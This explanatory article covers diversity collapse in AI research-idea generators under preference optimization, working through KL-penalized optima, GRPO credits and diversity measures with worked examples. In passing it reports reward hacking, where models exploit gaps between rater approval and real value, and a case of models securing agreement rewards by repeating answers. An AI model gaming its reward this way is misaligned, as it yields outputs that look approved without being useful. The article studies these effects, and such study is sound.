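# Loss of diversity in AI-generated research ideas under preference optimization

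## Idea generators, preference training and the measures of diversity

An idea generator is a language model, alone or inside a larger software agent, that proposes research ideas. Given a prompt with a topic or a seed paper, it returns a short text with a question, a method and perhaps a plan for testing it. These proposals are inexpensive to generate, so a laboratory can collect thousands of them, many more than its scientists have time to read. To deal with the surplus, developers can train a second model, called a research preference model, on ratings, review scores or citations to predict which of two ideas scientists would favor. They can use its scores to filter the ideas, or to train the generator to produce more of what the preference model rates highly. This kind of training is called preference optimization.

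Preference training may lead a generator to return repeatedly to a few widely approved directions. A direction is a family of ideas that share the same core method or question, whatever their wording, and a large fall in the number of distinct directions counts as diversity collapse. Language models may repeat themselves even before any research-specific training, general training after the initial stage may narrow their output, and training on a research reward may narrow it further. Evidence for the first two claims does not establish the third. Diversity is also hard to measure, because one measure can rise while another falls on the same set of texts.

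### Sampling ideas from a prompt

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts on different runs, so the simplest way to get many ideas is to send the prompt many times. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control the draw. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, while one above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which is typical of work in this area.

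Sampling a model many times does not guarantee many different ideas. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to generate a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They ran the same prompt 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, and more than 10% of the people were named Astrid. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem, because the quality of the answers fell sharply.

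When ideas are sampled separately, the prompt for each one doesn't include the others, so nothing in the procedure discourages repeats. A user can instead request ten ideas in one response, or paste the earlier ideas into the prompt and ask for something different. Either change can alter the variety of the ideas even if the model stays the same. Comparing two generators is therefore informative only if both received the same prompts under the same settings.

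The definitions below use an invented example. Suppose a researcher asks a generator ten times for a way to make a language model's answers to medical questions more reliable. Six of the ideas are to have the model retrieve documents before it answers, and two are to have it sample several answers and take a vote. One is to train a separate model to check the answers, and one is to break each question into simpler parts. The ten ideas fall into four directions, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1.

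### The steps of post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. The result is called the base model. All later training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with answers they consider good and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable, token by token. For an idea generator, the examples might be topics paired with abstracts of published papers. At this stage the model learns by imitating the examples, and its training includes no comparisons between better and worse answers.

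*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as three linked steps: people evaluate the model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their evaluations, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the common pairwise version, a person sees two outputs and picks one. The reward model gives each output a score r and predicts that a person will choose a over b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a scores 1 higher than b, and 95% when a scores 3 higher. Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

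This step matters for research ideas in two ways. First, the reward model learns to predict human approval, and Casper and colleagues point out that training can exploit any gap between what people approve of and what is good. In research, that gap may take years to show. Second, an ordinary reward model doesn't penalize repetition, because it scores each output separately. If it gives the first retrieval idea in the example a high score, it will give much the same score to the sixth.

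In the third step the generator produces ideas, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of ideas with high scores and lowers that of the rest. Left alone, this can carry the generator a long way from ordinary language, or into texts that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty and maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

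where π is the generator in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference optimization. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the generator's own outputs, of log π(y)/π_ref(y). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the generator concentrates on outputs that the reference model would seldom produce. The weight β sets the price of departure, and at the optimum each output's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

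GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a variant of the third step. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of outputs, computes their average reward, and credits each output with the difference between its reward and that average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the ten medical ideas form one group, and the reward model gives 0.8 to each of the six retrieval ideas and 0.5 to each of the other four. The average is 0.68. After division by the standard deviation, each retrieval idea gets a credit of about +0.8 and each of the others about −1.2. The update raises the probability of all six retrieval ideas, even though they are versions of one idea, because the calculation ignores similarity between outputs. The KL penalty in such runs can be very small. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, trained with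 groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Olmo 3, the open model family that Karouzos and colleagues analyze, was trained using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reinforcement learning loop. It works on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The pairs may come straight from human choices. A common alternative, as Lanchantin and colleagues describe it, is to sample a pool of outputs, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. The training loss for a pair is

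−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ).

Training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the reference model, and lowers that of the rejected one, until the gap between the two changes is large. β plays the same role here as in the penalty. With β at 0.1, a generator that has doubled the probability of the chosen idea and halved that of the rejected one has reached a value of only 0.53 inside the logarithm, where 1 would be a perfect score. To reach 0.95, the ratio between the two ideas' probabilities must shift by a factor of several trillion. A shift this large is plausible because the probability of a long text is a product over hundreds of tokens, but it shows how far a small β allows the generator to move from the reference model.

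### One prompt or many, wording or direction

"Diversity" can refer to the ideas that a generator gives for one prompt or across many prompts, and a generator can have much of one kind and little of the other. Suppose two generators each give ten ideas for each of ten topics, and each topic's ideas fall into four directions in the proportions 6, 2, 1 and 1. The first might propose the same four portable methods for every topic (retrieving, voting, checking and decomposing), so its hundred ideas would contain only four directions. The second might take four new directions for each topic, for a total of forty. The two would look equally varied on any single prompt. A generator could also give the same idea every time for a topic but a different idea for each topic, and so have no diversity within prompts and a good deal across them. Karouzos and colleagues compute every measure prompt by prompt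 and then average, so their figures concern diversity within prompts. They cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced both kinds.

For research, diversity across answers to different questions may matter more than diversity across repeated answers to the same question. Few scientists ask one question a thousand times, but many may use the same generator for different questions.

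The other distinction is between varied wording and varied directions. Of the six retrieval ideas, one may mention clinical guidelines, another "evidence-grounded generation", and a third may have a catchy acronym. A count of distinct words or phrases will rate them as diverse even though they all propose retrieval. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in creative writing. They measured variety of wording by counting distinct word sequences, with a correction for length, and variety of content by the distance between sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. From the base model to the final "Think" version of Olmo 3, which reasons before it answers, the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the content score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories had become more similar in content, but a measure of wording alone would have shown an increase in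 diversity.

### Near-duplicates and mean distance

Most measures of content start with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. The similarity of two texts is then measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The simplest way to use similarity is to count near-duplicates. A researcher sets a threshold, goes through the ideas in order, and marks an idea as a near-duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea exceeds the threshold. If the threshold separates the four directions of the example perfectly, the share of near-duplicates is 6 in 10 (five retrieval ideas and one voting idea). Other ways of counting give different results for the same set. Eight of the ten ideas match at least one other idea, and 16 of the 45 possible pairs match, or 36%. The share of near-duplicates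 also grows with the size of the sample. If a generator with only four directions produced a thousand ideas, its share would be 99.6%, even though its range of ideas would be no narrower. The measure also depends on the threshold, an objection that Friedman and Dieng (2022) raise in *The Vendi Score* against a related measure from drug discovery. A threshold that suits one embedding model may not suit another.

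Mean pairwise distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas, does not require a threshold. Suppose that ideas within a direction are identical and ideas in different directions are completely dissimilar. Of the 45 pairs, 16 then have distance 0 and 29 have distance 1, so the mean is 0.64. A related measure is the probability that two ideas drawn at random, with replacement, differ in direction: 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.58. This value is lower only because the same idea can be drawn twice.

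An average of this sort is easy to interpret, but it barely distinguishes between sets that contain many directions. If all directions are equally common and wholly dissimilar, the probability that two randomly drawn ideas differ is 0.995 with 200 directions and 0.990 with 100, so losing half of the directions lowers the average by only half a percentage point. Friedman and Dieng show the same flattening in the average dissimilarity that chemists use.

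Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested this on a larger scale by comparing 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories (variety), the evenness of their shares (balance), or the distance between them (disparity). In the medical example, variety is the four directions, balance is the proportions 6:2:1:1, and disparity is how different voting is from retrieval. A good measure should rank five sets of increasing diversity in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did fairly well on artificial vectors, but on sentences from Wikipedia its average correlation with the true order fell to about half. Several alternatives beat it on all three properties, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. No measure responded to only one property, so a drop in any of these scores doesn't show whether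 directions disappeared, became less even or moved closer together.

The advice needs some care when applied to research ideas. The benchmark used single sentences, whereas a research idea usually takes a paragraph or a page. The results also changed with the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with a second, and strong only on balance with a third.

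### Entropy, effective numbers and the Vendi score

If a reader, or a model acting as one, has sorted the ideas into directions, the effective number of directions, a measure from ecology, summarizes their diversity better than the mean distance does. It is the exponential of the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each direction. With shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and natural logarithms, the four terms are 0.31, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.23, and the entropy is 1.09. The entropy is hard to interpret by itself, but e^1.09 is about 3.0, which means the ten ideas are about as diverse as a set with three equally common directions. The effective number is 1 if all ideas share a direction and 4 if the four directions are equally common. Unlike the mean distance, it doubles when the number of equally common directions doubles.

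The Vendi Score also belongs to a family of measures. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, set out the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species, with an order q that sets how much weight rare species get. At order 0 every direction counts equally and the example scores 4. At order 1 it scores 3.0, the effective number above. At order 2 it scores 2.4, which is 1 divided by the probability (0.42) that two random ideas share a direction. At infinite order only the most common direction matters, and the score is 1/0.6, or 1.7. No single order is correct. Low orders arguably deserve attention in research, since an unusual direction may be worth more than its frequency suggests, but small samples are also most likely to miss rare directions.

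The main weakness of all such numbers is that they depend on how the ideas are labeled. If a stricter reader divides the six retrieval ideas by source, with two on clinical guidelines, two on trial reports and two on patient records, the counts become 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The effective number then rises from 3.0 to 5.7, although the ideas are the same. Comparing two generators therefore requires one labeling rule for both, preferably applied by someone who does not know which generator produced each idea.

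The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed, gives an effective number without labels. Its input is a table K of similarities between every pair of the n ideas, with 1 on the diagonal. (The similarity function must also be positive semidefinite, a condition that cosine similarity meets.) One divides the table by n, computes its eigenvalues λ, which are then never negative and sum to 1, and treats them as if they were shares:

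Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The worked example shows why this is reasonable. Let similarity be 1 within a direction and 0 across directions. If the ideas are grouped by direction, the table has four square blocks of ones, of sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1, and zeros elsewhere. Take a vector with equal entries for the six retrieval ideas and zeros for the rest. Multiplying it by the table gives six times the same vector, so 6 is an eigenvalue, which becomes 0.6 after division by ten. The other blocks give 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the remaining six eigenvalues are zero. The nonzero values are the shares of the directions, so the Vendi score is again about 3.0. Pasarkar and Dieng prove more generally that the nonzero eigenvalues are the class shares when items within a class are identical and items in different classes are completely dissimilar.

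Another property of the score, which Friedman and Dieng call partitioning, answers the earlier question about the ten topics. When groups of ideas have nothing in common, their combined score is a weighted geometric mean of the group scores, multiplied by the exponential of the entropy of the group sizes. Ten equal groups that each score 3.0 therefore score 30 together. If all ten topics instead share the same four directions, the hundred ideas together still score 3.0.

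With real embeddings, texts on the same topic tend to be similar whatever they propose, so the similarities are not just zeros and ones. The table below keeps the ten ideas and their directions and changes only the embedding similarities.

| Measure | Similarity 1 within a direction, 0 across | Similarity 0.9 within, 0.7 across |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates, threshold 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
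| Near-duplicates, threshold 0.95 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Near-duplicates, threshold 0.65 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Entropy over labeled directions | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Effective number of directions | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Vendi score | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Similarity across directions lowers the Vendi score here, and small differences within a direction raise it. With similarities of 0.9 within a direction and 0.5 across directions, these two errors happen to nearly cancel, and the score is 3.1. A Vendi score of 3 therefore does not prove that a reader would find three directions. The score is mostly useful for comparing sets of ideas when the embedding model, the topic and the number of ideas stay fixed. It is also not an independent check on the mean distance if both use the same similarities, as Karouzos and colleagues say of their own figures.

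The score is also insensitive to rare directions. In an illustration by Pasarkar and Dieng, a set with four classes of unequal size scores about 3, because the two very rare classes count as roughly one. Their lower-order versions of the score come closer to four. None of the measures in the table accounts for quality. Ten incoherent proposals with nothing in common would receive the maximum score of 10, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using a quality measure as well.

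### Different strategies in similar words

A more serious doubt is whether distance between embeddings tracks directions at all. The most careful test so far comes from mathematics. Lee and colleagues distinguish surface-level diversity (wording, notation and layout) from approach-level diversity (the variety of strategies among correct solutions to the same problem). They count two solutions as taking different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in the viewpoint from which they represent it, such as coordinates versus classical geometry.

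To test whether people can apply the definition, they had 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees judge 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two annotators per pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs overall, with 91% agreement in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Even in mathematics, then, it is not always clear whether two solutions take different approaches.

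Lee and colleagues then compared these labels with two standard measures, overlap of word pairs and cosine distance between embeddings. By both measures, some pairs of solutions with the same approach were far apart, and some with different approaches were close. They attribute these errors to two causes. The first is scaffolding, the material that almost every solution contains, such as the restated problem and the format of the answer. By their count of shared words, the median overlap was 61%, and both measures were much worse at distinguishing approaches on problems with high overlap. The second cause is paraphrase. When they had solutions reworded without changing the approach, light local edits were enough to push same-approach pairs farther apart than pairs with different approaches.

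The measures did no better on larger sets. Each of the five was tested on how often it gave the higher score to the set with more approaches, as judged by the language model GPT-5.2, which matched the human labels on 85% of pairs. The measures could usually tell one approach from two, but they did much worse at telling two from three or three from four. This limits their use for studying narrowing, because a generator seldom falls to a single approach, and the typical question is whether it has gone from many to somewhat fewer.

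Lee and colleagues use their own measure, coverage, which is the expected number of distinct approaches among a fixed number of correct solutions. In the medical example, four fresh draws would cover 2.3 directions on average and ten would cover 3.2, so the figure depends on the number of draws. On mathematics problems with 16 correct solutions each, GRPO lowered coverage from 2.30 to 1.79 for a model with 3 billion parameters and from 1.96 to 1.76 for one with 7 billion. A variant with an added reward for textual variety kept its texts varied, but its coverage ended lower than plain GRPO's, at 1.52 for both models. For the smaller model, four-fifths of the late gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach.

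It is uncertain how much of this carries over to research ideas. Mathematics problems have correct answers, and Lee and colleagues expect scientific discovery to need its own notion of strategic variety. But the two causes of failure seem at least as likely for research ideas. Proposals on one topic share a motivation, a vocabulary, the obvious datasets and often a template, and any of them can easily be reworded. A near-duplicate count from embeddings is best treated as provisional until people have read a sample of the pairs on both sides of the threshold.

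### Collapse compared with what

A low number on any of these measures shows a collapse only against some baseline, and the literature uses three.

The usual baseline for measuring a loss of diversity is an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Karouzos and colleagues compare the stages of Olmo 3 with its base model, using identical prompts and settings. Of the three comparisons, only this one can attribute a loss to training. However, part of a base model's variety consists of errors, so a model that stops making them will look less diverse. In mathematics or programming, researchers can compare only the correct answers, but there is currently no such check for research ideas.

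Comparisons with human work can show the effect of using a generator, but not which stage of training produced it. For example, Karouzos and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas. Such comparisons also depend on which humans are chosen, since one idea each from ten scientists will almost certainly look more diverse than ten ideas from one scientist. Even if the generator and the scientists each have an effective number of 3, their ideas could cover six directions with no overlap. Detecting this requires what Friedman and Dieng call a reference-based measure, which scores how much of a given collection the generator covers.

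The most demanding baseline is the full range of workable approaches. Mathematics again provides the clearest case. Lee and colleagues built a set of 469 problems, each with at least three approaches shown to work. GPT-5.2 proposed four approaches to each problem, a smaller model had to reach the right answer by following each one, and a judge confirmed that the surviving approaches were distinct. The coverage figures above come from 150 of these problems. The base models, at 2.30 and 1.96, already fell short of this standard before reinforcement learning began. If training leaves a generator as narrow as it was, the generator can therefore be narrow by this comparison and still show no collapse by the first. For an open research topic, nobody has a list of the workable directions. Researchers can pool ideas from many people and models as a substitute, but the pool will still miss any direction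 that none of them proposed.

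## Why maximizing a preference score concentrates a generator

A research preference model scores each idea separately, so even a good second idea lowers the average reward if it scores below the first. If training maximized only the average reward, an optimal generator could give the same top-scoring idea every time. Even when several ideas tie for the top score, producing only one of them earns the same average reward as producing them all, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out. The KL penalty rules out this extreme, and a short derivation shows exactly how much variety it preserves.

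### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all possible outputs y. To find the maximum, define a candidate distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this expression for r(y) in J cancels the reference model and leaves

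J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

The last line also shows that training pulls the generator toward a fixed target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The developer sets the target, perhaps without noticing, by choosing a reward, a reference model and a β. If the target is narrow, more computing power and a better optimizer only bring the generator closer to it.

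For any two outputs a and b, the constant Z cancels:

log[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β.

The ratio of two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose a generator has five directions, all equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For now, each direction counts as a single output.

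| Reward of the direction | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20% | 26.5% | 66.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 21.7% | 9.0% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16.0% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 11.9% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| Average reward | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of directions | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.04 |

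At a β of 0.02, the direction with a reward of 0.9 appears about once in 150 ideas, although its score is only 10% below the best. The last step in the table, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02, has the worst trade-off between reward and diversity. It adds about 0.04 to the average reward but removes more than half of the effective number of directions.

The formula uses only the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Whether a β of 0.1 is small or large therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

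*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option keeps a nonzero probability if the reference model gives it one, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse to a few outputs. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small for a user to ever see the option. In the example, the lowest-scoring direction keeps a probability of about 4 in a billion billion at a β of 0.02. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one output more than 10^43 times as probable as another that the reference model considers equally likely.

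### From a majority to near-unanimity

The rewards in the table were arbitrary. In preference training they come from people's choices, so one can write the generator's output directly in terms of how raters split. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the result that matters most here. Suppose a fraction p of raters prefer idea a to idea b. The usual pairwise reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, predicts this fraction as σ(r(a) − r(b)), so the best-fitting scores satisfy r(a) − r(b) = log[p/(1 − p)]. If the reference model finds the two ideas equally likely, the ratio formula becomes

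π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

With β at 1, a 60/40 split among raters gives a 60/40 split in the output. With β at 0.1, the odds are raised to the power of 10, so 1.5 to 1 becomes about 58 to 1, and the generator proposes the majority's idea 98% of the time. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% at the same β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51/49 split becomes 98/2.

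This is the core of the worry about consensus, because it happens even when the reward model records the split among raters exactly. Hiring more raters would only make the 60% figure more precise, and the generator would still give the minority's idea about once in sixty attempts.

A direction can dominate the output even if most raters prefer others. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to many options, assuming that a single set of scores can describe the raters' choices. Each option's probability is then proportional to its reference probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who like it best. Suppose that 30% of scientists favor one direction, and that 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% favor four others. If the output matched these shares, the effective number of directions would be 4.7. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the leading direction takes 85% of the output and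 the effective number falls to 1.6. The direction favored by 10% of scientists appears about once in 70,000 ideas.

These figures apply when the reward is the Bradley–Terry score itself. If a developer used the predicted probability of winning instead, the rewards for the 60/40 split would be 0.6 and 0.4, and a β of 0.1 would produce an 88/12 split. This amplification is much milder but still considerable.

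Whether the amplification does harm depends on why the raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues note a 37% disagreement rate in the chat dataset they use, much of it probably random error. Where disagreement is random error, sharpening works like a majority vote and removes mistakes. Someone who wants a single idea may also be well served by the one that most scientists favor. The harm appears when people draw many ideas. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a generator that nearly always tries classical methods will keep failing. Research is often similar, since the favored direction may fail for a reason that affects every version of it.

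### The penalty, the reference model or the objective

Researchers who accept the formula still disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, even though the optimum would be narrower without it, because the penalty puts two terms under a single weight, β. The negative of the KL divergence equals the generator's entropy, which favors variety, plus the average log probability that the reference model gives to the generator's outputs, which favors text with high probability under the reference model. Raising β to increase variety therefore also ties the generator more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues propose giving each term its own weight.

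GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the relative size of rewards and reference probabilities matter more for diversity than the type of divergence. Many researchers expected that reversing the divergence, from KL(π ‖ π_ref) to KL(π_ref ‖ π), would protect diversity, because the reversed form heavily penalizes a generator for dropping anything that the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for the reversed form, which is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. For the five directions at a β of 0.02, this formula gives an effective number of 1.4 rather than 1.04, and the weakest direction keeps about 0.5% of the output. The reversal helps somewhat in this example, but the generator remains narrow.

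Their title overstates their result, because they also show that some values of β allow several good outputs to stay common. In one of their simulations, the reference model gives an output with a reward of 0.75 a much higher probability than one with a reward of 1.0. After optimization, the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.13, and the higher-reward output is more common only when β is lower.

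*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the bias to the reference model. The paper studies the case where β is 1, in which the optimum would reproduce the raters' split if the reference model were neutral, but it rarely is. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, but the reference model produces b nine times as often as a. Multiplying the raters' odds by the reference model's gives the trained generator odds of (0.6 × 0.1) to (0.4 × 0.9), so it produces b 86% of the time even though most raters prefer a. If the reference model never produces a, the trained generator never does either. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. The bias persists even when the reward model represents preferences perfectly, and replacing the KL divergence with others in the same broad family doesn't remove it.

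To see how skewed reference models are in practice, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two language models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. Within a pair, the reference model usually assigned nearly all the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length explains part of this, since a longer response is usually far less probable than a shorter one. This weakens the evidence for a skew between research directions, because two texts can differ enormously in probability even if the reference model proposes their directions equally often.

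The accounts so far concern the destination of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu look at the path, and they argue that maximizing the average reward is sufficient to cause collapse. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they analyze a generator that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes by assigning each a number, its logit, which a softmax function converts into a probability. An outcome's advantage is its reward minus the current average. Under idealized gradient ascent, with p for the probability of an outcome and A for its advantage, the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

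d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j.

Training updates each outcome in proportion to its probability. Suppose two research directions tie for the best score, one making up 40% of the generator's ideas and the other 20%, and the remaining ideas score lower. The two have the same advantage, but the logit of the more common one rises twice as fast because the generator samples it twice as often. Its lead therefore grows even though its ideas are no better. Sinha and colleagues tested this prediction in a small grid world with four equally good regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

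The theorem does not show that collapse is inevitable. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities do not change. The rate of collapse also depends on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, a standard alternative, the change in each outcome's log probability depends only on its advantage, so tied outcomes keep their ratio. With a KL penalty, the optimum gives tied outcomes the ratio they have in the reference model. The theorem applies most directly to training without a KL penalty, such as the GRPO training of Olmo 3.

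### Raters who prefer typical text

All of these arguments take the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences already contain a push toward the ordinary. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before, and that they judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tendency typicality bias and model it as

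r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε,

where r_true is the real usefulness of an output, α is the strength of the bias and ε is a noise term. The log probability under a base model stands in for typicality. The noise can vary between prompts but not between outputs to the same prompt, so it cancels out of the optimum. Substituting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

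The exponent on the reference model exceeds 1 whenever α is positive, which makes common outputs even more common. This matters most among equally useful outputs, which would keep their reference proportions if there were no typicality bias. Suppose four equally useful directions have reference shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and α equals β, so that the exponent is 2. If each direction is treated as a single output, the shares become 86%, 10%, 2% and 2%, and the effective number of directions falls from 3.0 to 1.7.

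*Verbalized Sampling* takes its evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses, each matched on prompt and correctness rating, the more probable response tended to be rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another, each with a margin of 0.07. These values cannot be used in the exponent above because they are based on the average log probability per token and HelpSteer's own rating scale. Equal correctness is also a weak control, since a clear and complete answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and raters who reward it are not showing a bias.

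More data of the same kind would not remove such a tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a perfect estimate of what raters prefer still includes their typicality bias, or preference for the conventional. For research ideas, however, the sign of α is uncertain, because reviewers complain about incremental work and scientists who rate ideas for novelty may penalize familiar ones. A negative α would make the exponent smaller than 1 and spread the generator's output more evenly.

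### What GRPO adds

The optimum depends on the size of reward gaps, so a small gap should have a small effect. GRPO weakens this link by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Take a group with one idea from each of the five directions. The average reward is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the three best directions get credits of +1.09, +0.75 and +0.41, while the two weakest get −0.62 and −1.64. After enough updates the weak directions disappear, and a typical group contains only rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The credits are then +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The third direction's reward is still 0.8, but the algorithm now suppresses it. Once only the top two remain, they get +1 and −1. Without the division, the credits would be +0.05 and −0.05, and the pressure would fade as the remaining scores converged.

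A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the reference model finds two outputs equally likely, and they score 0.80 and 0.79. At a β of 0.1, the KL-penalized optimum is 52/48. Now suppose training uses GRPO's division, with groups of eight and the KL penalty applied separately from the reward. Once the better output dominates, nearly every group that contains both has seven copies of it and one of the other, and the credits in such a group don't depend on the size of the score gap. On average, the penalty balances the push from these credits only when the log odds reach about √7/β, or 26, which is several hundred billion to one. An actual run would stall earlier, because the weaker output would stop appearing in any group. When all the outputs in a group score the same, every credit is zero and the reward has no effect.

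The calculation assumes that nothing else makes the scores vary. If differences in wording move scores by 0.1, the standard deviation is also about 0.1, and a gap of 0.01 between directions gets only about a tenth of the push. Dividing by the standard deviation is therefore most dangerous when the preference model scores very consistently, or near the end of training, when the texts have become similar.

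Some developers may replace scores with win rates, so that the reward for an idea is the share of the other ideas in its group that it beats. This discards the size of the gaps between scores. It also lets the popularity of a direction lower the credit of its rivals, and it gives no credit for being different. In the earlier medical example, six of the ten ideas proposed retrieval, two voting, one checking and one decomposing the question. Suppose the preference model always ranks them in that order, and versions of the same idea tie, which counts as half a win. In a group with one idea of each kind, voting beats two of its three rivals, for a win rate of 0.67, and gets positive credit. In the group of ten, each voting idea loses to all six retrieval ideas and has a win rate of 0.28, so its credit is negative. Each retrieval idea ties with its copies and beats the other four ideas, for a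 win rate of 0.72.

Rewards based on agreement are the extreme case of this concentration. Some methods train models on mathematics without answer keys by rewarding outputs that match the majority answer in their group. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a shortcut under this reward, in which the model secures agreement by repeating an answer instead of improving its reasoning. A research preference model does not measure agreement within the group, so the comparison holds only if scientists tend to approve of the ideas the generator already proposes most often.

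It is also uncertain which optimum GRPO approaches. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO's usual KL penalty may have estimated the reversed divergence by accident. If so, the gentler formula with Λ would better describe the penalty's effect.

### Conditions that weaken the argument

A large β prevents concentration but limits the gain in reward. At a β of 1, the five directions keep an effective number of 4.8 mainly because training has changed little, and the average reward rises only from 0.68 to 0.76. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a strong penalty keeps the model close to a reference model that people like less.

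Concentration also doesn't increase when all directions earn the same reward, because the optimum leaves their proportions unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this means a rare direction doesn't become more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one at any β. A generator that starts with one dominant direction will therefore keep it.

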